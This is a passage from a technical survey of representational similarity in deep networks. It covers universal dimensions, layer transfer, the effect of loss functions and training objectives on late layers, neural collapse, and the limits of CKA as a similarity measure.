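| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | No guarantee |

In this example the guarantee is strongest near the output, but measured similarity in vision networks is usually highest near the input. These results are consistent because the formula gives only a minimum, and early layers may be similar for other reasons. However, the theorem does not explain why similarity falls with depth.

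The first-epoch result does not contradict the theorem either. The theorem describes networks that have solved a task, and does not specify when their similarity must appear. Two networks could become similar early because of the images and remain similar later because the task allows few alternatives. But the result does challenge the use of contravariance to explain the similarity researchers have measured. If most of it is present while accuracy is still well below its peak, the need to reach that peak can't have produced it. The decline that Mehrer and colleagues observed also fits poorly with the principle, although CIFAR-10, with only ten classes, may not be hard enough to test it.

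A more direct test would vary the difficulty of the task. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that did this with recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time. Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar across seeds, even though their weights became more different. The block structures in oversized ResNets are also broadly consistent with the principle, because seeds differed most where there was spare capacity. However, the theorem's minimality condition concerns redundant neurons within a layer, whereas a block consists of redundant layers.

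Contravariance theory also suggests that a depth profile depends on where in each layer researchers measure. Imran Thobani and colleagues found that AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds were close to a linear match before each layer set negative totals to zero, and much less so afterwards. The next layer's weights brought them closer together again. A profile that includes measurements from before and after the zeroing step would therefore zigzag instead of falling smoothly.

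For vision transformers, the theory predicts matching neurons inside the blocks that process each token, but not in the running total that every block adds its output to. Kapoor and colleagues looked for matching neurons in the summary token, which is part of that running total, so their negative result does not count against the theory. Further measurements are needed to determine whether such matches exist inside the blocks.

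### A few dimensions shared at every depth

A single score for a whole layer can hide a small part that nearly all networks have in common. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, looked for this part by splitting each layer's representation into its principal components, which they call dimensions. They used regression to predict each dimension's values from the activations of each of the other networks in the set, then averaged the accuracy on held-out images. This average, which they call the dimension's universality, is close to 1 for a dimension that all the networks share and close to 0 for one found in a single network.

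They applied this to four sets of networks, leaving out the final classification layer:

| What differed within the set | Networks | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers | 149,743 |
| Training objective | 9 ResNet-50 networks | 43,132 |
| Seed, without training | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 9,413 |

In all three trained sets, most dimensions had a universality score near 0, but a few scored close to 1. Chen and Bonner found these shared dimensions in every layer they sampled, including the deepest, though they had expected that they might be concentrated in early layers. The distribution of scores changed little with depth. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025), the published version, also reports shared dimensions across networks with different training data.

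This is compatible with the fall in similarity that Kapoor and colleagues measured. Chen and Bonner score each dimension separately, however little the representation varies along it, but a score for a whole layer depends much more on the directions with the most variation. Two late layers can therefore have a few dimensions that match almost perfectly and still be only moderately similar overall.

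Networks can share a dimension without having learned it. Some dimensions of untrained networks also had high universality, because random filters respond to the same regularities in photographs. To distinguish these from learned ones, Chen and Bonner used brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 images. The most universal dimensions of trained networks were much easier to predict from brain activity than the rest, a relationship that was far weaker in untrained networks. Reducing each trained network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions also had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain.

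Some of the shared late dimensions seem to represent the content of an image. Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal dimensions from the layer before the output, using the networks with different training objectives, and drew a two-dimensional map that places images with similar values on these dimensions close together. Animals, food and sports formed separate groups. Because the map combines 100 dimensions, it doesn't establish that any single dimension stands for a concept such as "animal". Images of food or sports also tend to share colours and backgrounds, which could contribute to the grouping.

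*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It divides the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and measures how consistently each one reappears in other models. The most universal dimensions were the easiest to interpret and mainly separated kinds of objects. Dimensions specific to one model were more related to lower-level visual properties and varied more among images of the same kind. Universal dimensions also better predicted people's similarity judgements and activity in a high-level area of the macaque visual cortex.

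Mehrer and colleagues found a comparable division. Networks trained from different seeds were far more similar in the average position of each class than in the positions of the images within it. Even the most universal dimensions in the 162 models were not perfectly shared, and the dimensions specific to individual models contributed just as much to how each model arranged its images, so these two results don't mean that late layers as a whole converge on human concepts.

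## How later layers become specific to a task and a training objective

To find out which layers depend on the task or the training objective, researchers have to change one of them and see which layers change, because networks that differ only in their random seed share both.

### Copying layers from one task to another

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested how general features are by copying layers from one network to another. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network matched the 62.5% accuracy of a network trained entirely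 on B, the copied features were general, at least with respect to B.

Accuracy could be lower because the copied features suit A better than B, or because freezing them itself reduces accuracy. In the original network, the third and fourth layers learned together and adjusted to each other. When a new fourth layer is trained on top of a frozen third one, training may never reach weights that work as well with it, even though such weights exist. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation.

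To separate the two causes they needed a control in which only the second could operate. They copied the first n layers of the network trained on B, froze them and retrained the rest on B again. These features can't be wrong for the task, because the original network reached 62.5% with them, so any loss must come from broken co-adaptation. Suppose accuracy fell by 5 points in the control and by 6 points with layers from A. Specificity would then account for only 1 point, but without the control all 6 would look like specificity. (The subtraction assumes that A's features are about as hard to build on as B's.)

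| Layers copied | Loss with layers from B | Loss with layers from A | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | Almost none | – |
| 3 | Some | Slight | Co-adaptation |
| 4 or 5 | Largest | Clear | Co-adaptation |
| 6 or 7 | Little | Clear | Specificity |

So transfer does not begin to fail at the point where features become specific to the task. Co-adaptation may also explain why Babaiee and colleagues' networks lost accuracy with frozen channel-mixing weights learned on the same dataset. When Yosinski and colleagues let the copied layers continue to learn, the control no longer lost accuracy, and networks that started with layers from A ended up 1.6% more accurate, on average, than networks trained only on B.

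A random split is a mild test because it puts similar classes in both halves. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, so each half gets six or seven, and a network trained on either half learns features for recognising cats. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split, with 551 classes of man-made things in one set and 449 classes of natural things in the other, assigning 68 of the classes by hand. With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by 25%, compared with 8% for the random split, so how specific a layer is depends on which two tasks one compares.

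Even layers from the dissimilar task worked better than frozen random weights. Accuracy fell with one random layer and was close to chance with three or more. Chowers and Weiss, however, found almost no loss from a random first layer in deep VGG networks. The two studies used different networks and images, and Yosinski and colleagues suspected that other training settings would have improved the results with their random layers.

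### Changing the loss function

Splitting the classes changes the images as well as the labels. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, kept both the same and changed only the formula that scores the errors. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine loss functions. The standard one is softmax cross-entropy. If the network gives each class k a score z_k and the correct class is c, the loss is

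−z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k),

which is small when the correct class scores well above the others. Sigmoid cross-entropy instead treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error penalises each score for missing a fixed target. Cosine softmax ignores the size of the representation and uses only its direction.

Networks trained with different losses had similar representations in most layers, as measured by CKA. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of the 16 blocks onward. In these later blocks, two networks trained with softmax from different seeds resembled each other more than either resembled a network trained with another loss. Similarity between seeds also tends to fall with depth, but that alone would not explain the differences between losses.

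The losses differed in how tightly they packed each class together. Kornblith and colleagues measured this in the layer before the output, with

R² = 1 − d_within / d_total,

where d_within is the average cosine distance between images of the same class and d_total is the average over all pairs of images. If these are 0.2 and 0.8, R² is 0.75. They also froze the trained networks and used this layer's activations to train linear classifiers for eight other datasets. The table includes the results for one of them, a collection of car photographs.

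| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation (R²) | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% |

Across the nine losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. This is probably because training on ImageNet's labels doesn't reward a network for preserving differences within a class. If two car models belong to the same ImageNet class, a loss can pull their representations together without lowering ImageNet accuracy, but this removes the information the new classifier needs to distinguish them.

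The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single number, the temperature in cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. The exception was the pets dataset, where 25 of the 37 cat and dog breeds are also ImageNet classes. Transfer to it was slightly better at slightly higher separation. So the late layers had overfitted to the ImageNet classes rather than to the training images. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the whole network on the new task, the choice of loss made little difference, because that training changes the late layers most.

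Work on neural collapse, the extreme form of this separation, supports the same conclusion. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that the strongly collapsed projector of a small vision transformer had an average error of 63.5% on eight new datasets, compared with 52.6% for the less collapsed encoder.

### Training with and without labels

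All nine losses use labels. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, compared ordinary classifiers with networks trained by SimCLR, which uses none. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it differently. For versions i and j of the same picture, the loss is

−log [exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ)],

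where s is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a temperature and the sum covers all the other pictures in the batch. This is softmax cross-entropy again, except that the correct answer for each picture is its own altered twin instead of a class.

Both kinds of network were ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, with three seeds each. Each block in a ResNet computes an update and adds it to a running total. The running totals of the two kinds of network were similar through the early and middle layers and diverged rapidly in the last of the four groups of blocks. The updates themselves were similar only in the very early layers. Grigg and colleagues concluded that the networks reach similar representations by different means. Some of that similarity may come from the early blocks, since the running total carries their updates forward.

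To study the last layers, Grigg and colleagues altered the test images in two different ways and compared each network's representations of the two sets. In SimCLR networks, the two sets of representations became more alike with depth, most of all in the last few layers. In the classifiers, they became less alike until the final group of blocks, where the trend reversed slightly, so learning classes had not taught these networks to ignore alterations. The classifiers' representations moved sharply towards the class labels in that final group. SimCLR's moved towards the labels more gradually, although its training never used them, so learning to ignore alterations had taught the SimCLR networks something about classes. The comparison was a little uneven because each network was tested on the kinds of alterations used in its own training, and the classifiers' were weaker.

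Late layers of two networks can differ according to CKA and still be compatible. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal (2021) stitched together supervised and self-supervised networks of the same architecture and found no drop in performance. The layer that connects them can discard directions that the second network doesn't use, but CKA still counts those directions as differences.

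### Objectives that change early layers

So far the objective has mattered mainly near the output, but this depends on which objectives one compares. *Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) compares three self-supervised vision transformers with the same design, trained on the same ImageNet images. MoCo-V3 and DINO learn to match different views of a picture, much as SimCLR does. MAE hides patches of the picture and learns to fill in the missing pixels. MoCo-V3 and DINO had very similar representations except in the last three of their 12 blocks. MAE differed from both early on, and was much less similar to them overall than they were to each other. The first quarter of its layers resembled the first half of theirs, and its remaining layers resembled their second half.

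The training objective affected how similar two networks were more than the architecture did. A convolutional network and a transformer that both learned by matching views were more similar than a transformer that matched views and one that filled in missing pixels. The objective also affected which layers held class information. For MAE, which fills in pixels, a linear classifier reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet using only the last layer and 70.1% using all layers. For DINO and MoCo-V3, which match views, adding the other layers lowered accuracy slightly, because the last layer already contained nearly everything the classifier could use.

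Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, studied what late layers retain in two classifiers (ViT and ConvNeXt), the self-supervised model DINOv2, and iGPT, which predicts an image's next pixel as a language model predicts the next token. They sorted images into nine overlapping groups by edge density, colour warmth and texture, then measured the share of each image's ten nearest neighbours that had a group in common with it. In early layers this share was above 48% for all four models, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. It fell substantially in the late layers of the classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT.

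To compare images by meaning, Mahaut and Baroni used photographs that several people had named, and measured how many names neighbouring images shared. This overlap rose with depth in the classifiers and DINOv2. In iGPT it was low throughout and highest in the middle layers. That fits iGPT's objective, because knowing that a picture shows a dog helps to predict pixels, but the output must still be a pixel. DINOv2 kept both kinds of information to the end, and its late layers predicted which images were neighbours in ViT's layers better than ViT predicted neighbours in DINOv2's layers. However, the four models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the objective may not be the only cause of these contrasts.

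Training a model to match images with text can also leave its most general features in layers before the output. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a vision model Meta trained this way has its best all-purpose representations in intermediate layers.

Language models also differ in their training objectives, as MAE and DINO do. Most predict the next token, but diffusion language models learn to restore a whole passage from noise. According to *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), models trained from scratch by diffusion have more redundant early layers and a weaker bias towards recent tokens than next-token models.

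### The objective and similarity across many models

Each of these studies compares a few models on one or two image datasets. Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, using one late layer from each model. For each dataset, they computed the CKA of every pair of models, then checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one dataset, such as photographs of flowers, were also the most similar on another, such as medical images. The correlation of the pairs' similarities between datasets averaged 0.756.

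This consistency across datasets depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between supervised models and models trained on images with text. Models trained on images with text were the most similar to each other, while self-supervised models were less similar but kept the same order of similarity from one dataset to the next. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie late features to particular categories, so the features work less well on images outside those categories.

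They also point out two other possible explanations. Only the models trained with text used the largest datasets, so the effect of the objective is hard to separate from that of the data. The layer they took from self-supervised models may also be further from the training objective than the layer they took from classifiers. If so, part of the difference comes from comparing layers at different stages of specialisation.

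Many pairs of accurate models had low similarity on ImageNet, while accurate models were nearly always similar on datasets restricted to one kind of thing, such as flowers. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more clues, including the background, so models can classify them accurately in more ways. If so, high accuracy on a broad task is not enough to make models' late layers similar.

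Networks trained on two objectives can also agree on which inputs are neighbours but differ in the distances between them. Shi and colleagues proved this for a simplified model of contrastive learning, the family of methods that includes SimCLR. With enough data, two learners with different contrastive objectives rank all distances between inputs in the same order, because both learn the same underlying relation but transform it by different increasing functions. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 3 for one learner might be 1, 4 and 9 for the other. CKA could detect this difference, but neighbour overlap would not. Tests on the simplified model confirmed the main predictions, but several of these predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

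### Useful features and shared features

Copying a layer to a new task measures whether its features are useful there, not whether other networks learn the same features. The second layer of Yosinski and colleagues' network was general because it also worked on the other half of ImageNet, but the network trained on that half could still have learned a different and equally good second layer.

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, showed that networks can miss features that would be useful for other tasks. They trained ten ResNet-50s, differing only in their random seed, on ImageNet, then joined the activations of their next-to-last layers and trained linear classifiers on the combined representation. Compared with a single network, this raised accuracy on ImageNet only from 75.6% to 78.4%, but raised it from 37.9% to 49.7% on iNaturalist,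 a dataset of plant and animal species.

Extra size explains only part of the gain. Four networks trained separately reached 46.6% on iNaturalist, while the same four-part network trained as a whole reached 41.9%. The seeds had therefore led to different features, many of them redundant for ImageNet but helpful for telling species apart. Zhang and Bottou count representation Φ₁ as adding information to Φ₂ if

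C(Φ₁ ∪ Φ₂) < C(Φ₂),

where C is the lowest expected loss a linear classifier can reach. This is a narrow sense of information, since a network might contain a feature in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

Whether a feature adds information depends on the task and on the features the network has already learned. If fur texture is enough to recognise every dog in the training set, a detector for ear shape doesn't lower the error, so nothing in training favours keeping it. A network trained from another seed might learn ear shape first and never need texture. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to remove such spare features. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10, but its features scored only 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the scores were 91.4% and 49.7%.

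Networks can also share features that are of little use beyond the task they were trained on. Mehrer and colleagues' networks agreed most on the average positions of classes, which don't help much in distinguishing two kinds of car within the same class. A high similarity score between the late layers of two classifiers may therefore come from the labels they share, and is weak evidence of whether a network with another objective would learn the same features.

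Even when training on one task clearly helps a network learn another, the two tasks may not share meaningful features. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained a small convolutional network to memorise random labels for CIFAR-10 images and then gave it a new set of random labels. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch on the first set saved about one epoch on the second. For a while, training on images of random pixels saved even more, although they contain nothing to recognise.

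Yu and Guth traced part of the benefit to the size of the weights. The last layer's weights had grown almost 24-fold, and scaling them back to their original size removed the benefit from that layer. The benefit from the convolutional layers remained after rescaling and came partly from the covariance of their weights. Studies that measure transfer by training speed therefore need to control for weight size. The problem is less serious for Yosinski and colleagues, who measured accuracy at the end of training and always trained the last layer from scratch.

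## How the labels force final layers to agree

Two classifiers trained on the same labels can develop nearly identical final representations, whatever the images show. This happens through neural collapse, in which the classes form a rigid arrangement in the layer before the class scores. Neural collapse develops when training continues long after the network stops making errors on its training images.

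### The four properties of collapse

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes neural collapse based on 480 trained image classifiers, covering three kinds of architecture and seven datasets. The loss can keep falling after the network stops making errors on the training data, because softmax cross-entropy approaches zero only as the correct class's score moves further and further ahead of the others.

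Let h be the final representation of a training image, μ_c the average of h over the images of class c, and μ_G the average over all images. The centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G. The network gives class c the score w_c · h + b_c and picks the class with the highest score. With C classes of equal size, Papyan and colleagues found that training approaches four properties:

- Variation within each class vanishes, so h → μ_c for every training image of class c.
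- The centred class means become equally long and equally far apart, with cos(m_c, m_c′) → −1/(C−1) for every pair of different classes.
- The classifier's weights line up with the class means, so w_c → α · m_c, with the same α for every class.
- The network's decision becomes a matter of distance, and it picks the class whose mean μ_c is nearest to h.

Points arranged as in the second property form a regular simplex. For three classes, the simplex is an equilateral triangle, with centred means at points such as (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The cosine between any two means is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. For four classes, the means form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand classes the means are almost perpendicular.

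The value −1/(C−1) follows from centring. The centred means add up to zero, so the product of m_1 with their sum is also zero. If each has length r and every angle is θ, this gives

r² + (C−1) · r² · cos θ = 0,

and therefore cos θ = −1/(C−1). The same reasoning creates a trap for anyone measuring collapse. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that the average cosine equals −1/(C−1) for any centred vectors of equal length, however they are arranged. Four class means at the corners of a square have cosines of −1 across the diagonals and 0 along the sides. These average −1/3, exactly as in a tetrahedron. Evidence of a simplex therefore has to show that the individual cosines are equal, which Papyan and colleagues did by tracking their spread.

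Papyan and colleagues also proved that the two properties of the classifier follow from the two properties of the representations. Once the representations of each class have shrunk to a point and these points form a simplex, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to the class means and assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

### Why training leads to a simplex

Most explanations of collapse rely on a simplification from *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). A large network can give its training images almost any final representations, so the theory leaves out the earlier layers and lets training choose each image's representation directly. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, studied this version of the training objective:

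(1/N) · Σᵢ loss(W hᵢ + b, yᵢ) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

Here N is the number of images, hᵢ and yᵢ are the representation and label of image i, W holds the classifier's weights, and H holds all the representations. The last three terms are weight decay, which penalizes large values.

If W and b are fixed, the best hᵢ for each image depends only on its label, because the formula contains no other information about the image. The penalty on H ensures that there is only one best choice, so every image in a class gets the same representation.

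The simplex comes from the balance between the loss and the penalties. Larger weights and representations would widen the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores, but weight decay limits their size. Each increase in a gap lowers the loss by less than the one before, so widening the narrowest gaps helps most. If all classes have the same number of images, the arrangement with the lowest total of loss and penalties makes every gap equal. Zhu and colleagues proved that the simplex is the only optimum, up to rotation and scale, provided the layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes. They also proved that if the layer has at least one more neuron than there are classes, training can't get stuck at a worse local minimum.

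Real training penalises the weights of all the layers instead of the representations. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with each kind of penalty and found similar collapse. All three optimisation algorithms they compared also led to collapse, although the resulting networks had notably different accuracy on test images.

### Why collapsed networks have a CKA of 1

Since the theory leaves out the content of the images, two collapsed networks must agree for reasons that have nothing to do with that content. In a fully collapsed network, the table of products that linear CKA uses has this entry for images i and j:

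r² if they have the same label, and −r²/(C−1) if they have different labels.

With three classes, the table entry for two dog photographs is r², and the entry for a dog and a lorry is −r²/2. A second collapsed network trained on the same labels has the same table, except that its class means may have a different length, r′. The two tables are therefore proportional. CKA ignores overall scale, so it is exactly 1, even if the networks have different seeds, widths or architectures. Procrustes similarity is also perfect after rescaling, because a rotation or reflection can turn one simplex into the other.

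Two networks close to full collapse could have a CKA close to 1 and almost no nearest neighbours in common. At full collapse, all images of a class are at distance zero from each other, so their nearest neighbours are undefined. Just before that point, tiny leftover differences determine which images are nearest. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if these differences are unrelated in the two networks, an image's ten nearest neighbours in one network are a random choice from the other 4,999 images of its class, and the expected overlap is 10/4,999, or about 0.002.

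Some experiments fit the prediction that collapse makes final layers more similar. *Towards understanding neural collapse in supervised contrastive learning* (2023) reports that the linear match between ResNet-50 representations improved significantly after collapse set in, but not before. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), the activations of independently trained networks varied mostly along about C−1 directions, as a simplex requires. However, the activations already varied this way before the collapse phase, and the networks remained distinguishable by careful measurement afterwards.

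### Collapse on random labels

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the content of the images matters by replacing every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. They trained ResNet-18 and a four-layer fully connected network at several widths. Networks wide enough to memorise the labels also collapsed, and the wider ones collapsed more completely. A class might contain a random mixture of frogs, ships and horses, but these networks still gave all the images in a class nearly the same representation.

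Two networks that fully collapse on the same random labels therefore have a CKA of 1 on their training images. This agreement can't be evidence that they discovered the same structure in the world, because classes defined by random labels don't reflect any.

If one network collapses on the true labels and another on random labels, their representations have the same shape, but each corner holds different images. Each representation varies equally in nine directions, so the formula for chance-level CKA gives an expected value of 9/49,999, or about 0.0002, for the 50,000 training images. For the same images, then, CKA can be 1 or nearly 0 depending only on whether the networks' labels match. Null calibration, which subtracts the score expected from shuffled inputs, doesn't remove the agreement between networks with the same labels, because that agreement is real and far above chance, even though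 it comes from the labels.

Training on the same random labels does not make whole networks alike. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) compared groups of five networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 until its loss was near zero. Networks that had memorised the same random labels were less similar to each other than networks trained on the true labels were. They were also no more similar to each other than to a network trained on the true labels. The comparison used a version of CCA and covered every layer, whereas collapse guarantees agreement only at the end of the network and only on the training images.

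### How complete collapse is in practice

Collapse is far from complete on unseen images. A collapsed network correctly classifies any image whose representation is exactly at its class's mean, but Papyan and colleagues' ResNet for ImageNet classified only 64.45% of test images correctly, so the representations of at least 35% were not at their class means. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) likewise found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse on test images. In several settings, stronger collapse on the training images was associated with worse performance on test images or new tasks.

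The labels fix only the average representation of each class, not how individual images scatter around it. This may explain why Mehrer and colleagues' networks agreed more on class averages than on individual test images.

Even on training images, the scatter within each class is small but not random. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network until its representations appeared to collapse. They then clustered the representations without using the original labels. The clusters recovered the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The representations still differed between the two classes in each pair, although the training labels did not distinguish them.

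Collapse can also begin before the final layer. Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most intermediate layers, usually increasing with depth. Almost all of the reduction in variation within classes happened in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means grew steadily throughout the network. On simple datasets, the shallower layers were enough to separate the classes. Labels can therefore influence layers well before the last when the task is easy. However, *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that even the deepest layers usually stop short of exact collapse.

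The simplex requires classes of equal size. If some classes are much more common than others, the best arrangement is lopsided, and in severe cases the rarest classes can merge. This arrangement still depends only on the labels and their frequencies, so the same unbalanced labels could lead two networks to agree.

### Tokens as classes in language models

A language model that predicts the next token is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) point out that such models meet none of the conditions for full collapse. A simplex with a corner for each of the 29,233 tokens in their vocabulary needs 29,232 dimensions, but their widest model had 1,024. Some tokens are far more common than others. Training usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before the errors disappear. The text is also ambiguous. Over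 half the stories in their dataset begin with "Once upon a time", and about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The model gives identical openings the same representation, which can't be at both the comma's class mean and another token's.

Wu and Papyan trained small models with 30 designs of varying width and depth for up to ten passes through the data. In larger and longer-trained models, variation within each token class was smaller relative to the distance between classes, and the class means were spread more evenly in all directions. The classifier's weights did not line up better with the class means as the models grew.

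The evidence that variation shrinks with size is weaker than it appears, because of how Wu and Papyan measured it. For each pair of tokens they used

(σ² + σ′²) / (2‖μ − μ′‖⁴),

where σ² and σ′² are the variances within the two classes and μ and μ′ their means. The standard measure has a power of 2 instead of 4. With the higher power, doubling every activation divides the score by four even though the arrangement is unchanged, and Wu and Papyan also found that class means lie further from the centre in wider models. In earlier work, Abrahao used the same measure and found a large trend with model size, which he now attributes to this effect.

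Abrahao's newer measurements avoid the problem by dividing the total variance into shares. He grouped tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their class means and examined a layer near the output of each of 14 models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 13 of the models, differences between contexts followed by the same token accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance, differences between tokens in the same category for 4% to 13%, and differences between categories for 4% to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose class means were unusual in lying almost along one line, but context still accounted for 69% of its variance. The shares did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

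On this evidence, most of the variation near the output of a language model is of the kind that full collapse would remove. Abrahao argues that the model needs some of it. Take a category with two tokens, "ill" and "sick", and let q be the probability of "ill" when one of them comes next. If q varies with the context, the representation must vary too, since the model computes q from it. Abrahao proved that the spread D of the representations, their average squared distance from their mean, satisfies

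D ≥ 16 · q̄(1 − q̄) · I / R²,

where q̄ is the average of q, I is the information that the context gives about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' weight vectors. Suppose q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is about 0.37, so with R = 2 the spread must be at least 0.37. If context made no difference to the choice, I would be zero and the formula would allow full collapse.

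The proof covers only categories of two tokens. Abrahao tested a closely related inequality on 286 pairs of tokens in four models, and it held for all of them. This inequality sets a minimum for the variance of the difference between two tokens' scores. The typical variance was 21 times that minimum, so the theorem explains why some spread must remain but not how much.

Longer contexts are less often ambiguous, because a long passage hardly ever occurs twice with different continuations. If each context has just one label, the theory predicts that training will eventually erase every similarity between contexts that isn't reflected in the labels. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with small transformers and artificial languages. In one language, each input named a shade of red or blue and a variety of one of four shapes, and the label gave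 only the basic color and shape, such as "red circle". Each combination was a separate label, so nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

Early in training, the final representations grouped inputs that shared a colour or a shape. With enough training and capacity, this grouping faded and the representations moved towards a simplex of the eight labels. The labels' influence was generally strongest near the output, while groupings by colour and shape could remain visible in earlier and middle layers. Two such models could therefore agree on colours and shapes early in training and only on labels later, and a high final-layer score would not distinguish these cases.

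Real language models don't complete this process. Abrahao found that in the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps and fell to 5% to 7% by the middle of training. It then rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes. The labels therefore constrain the final layers of language models less than those of image classifiers.

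### Agreement on categories and on individual images

Even partial collapse can dominate a similarity score. Suppose two image classifiers with ten classes have identical class means, up to rotation, but only half the variance in each is between classes. The other half is variation within classes, spread evenly over 500 directions and unrelated in the two networks. With many images, their CKA is

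(0.5²/9) / (0.5²/9 + 0.5²/500) ≈ 0.98.

The CKA score is nearly perfect even though the networks represent differences between images of the same class in completely unrelated ways. The class means dominate it because their variance lies in only nine directions. If the variation within classes were confined to ten directions, CKA would be 0.53.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that this is a general problem with CKA, which combines agreement on categories with agreement on individual images. When the images cover many categories, the score mostly measures whether both networks can do the same task. The paper draws on two winning entries in a contest at ICLR 2026, one for finding images on which vision models disagree and one for finding models that agree.

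For the first entry, Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes choosing 1,000 images to make the average CKA of about 141 models as low as possible. It splits each representation X into the class means M and the deviations from them W, so that the table of products becomes

XXᵀ = MMᵀ + MWᵀ + WMᵀ + WWᵀ.

If all the images belong to one class, centring removes M and leaves only the deviations. The entrants therefore used only photographs of dogs and their wild relatives, and searched 6,250 of them for the subset on which the networks disagreed most. The average CKA was about 0.45.

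The search makes this figure lower than it would be for a typical set of dog photographs. The photographs also came from 125 ImageNet classes, mostly breeds, so the restriction left some of the category signal in place, although *Dogs aren't Cars* claims that it removed the signal entirely. If two networks trained on ImageNet's labels had fully collapsed on these photographs, each breed would be at its own corner of the simplex and their CKA would still be 1. The low score is therefore also evidence that the networks had not fully collapsed on them.

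The other Re-Align entry, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, looked for the 20 models with the highest average CKA. A group of mostly small convolutional networks scored highest, at 0.76, although the entrants had expected vision transformers to win. They suggest that small networks lack the capacity for individual differences and rely on the category structure that every competent classifier needs. But a group of larger convolutional networks scored 0.74, so the difference between convolutional networks and transformers may matter more than size.

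Comparing two classifiers within a class is a better test of whether they learned the same things about the world. Researchers would take unseen images with the same training label, measure similarity among those images alone, and average the results over classes. For a baseline, they would shuffle the images only within each class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the chance level of neighbour overlap with k = 10 is 10/49, or about 0.20. Networks that agreed only on the labels would score no higher. A higher score would mean that they also share distinctions the labels did not require, although these might be as simple as grass or snow in the background.

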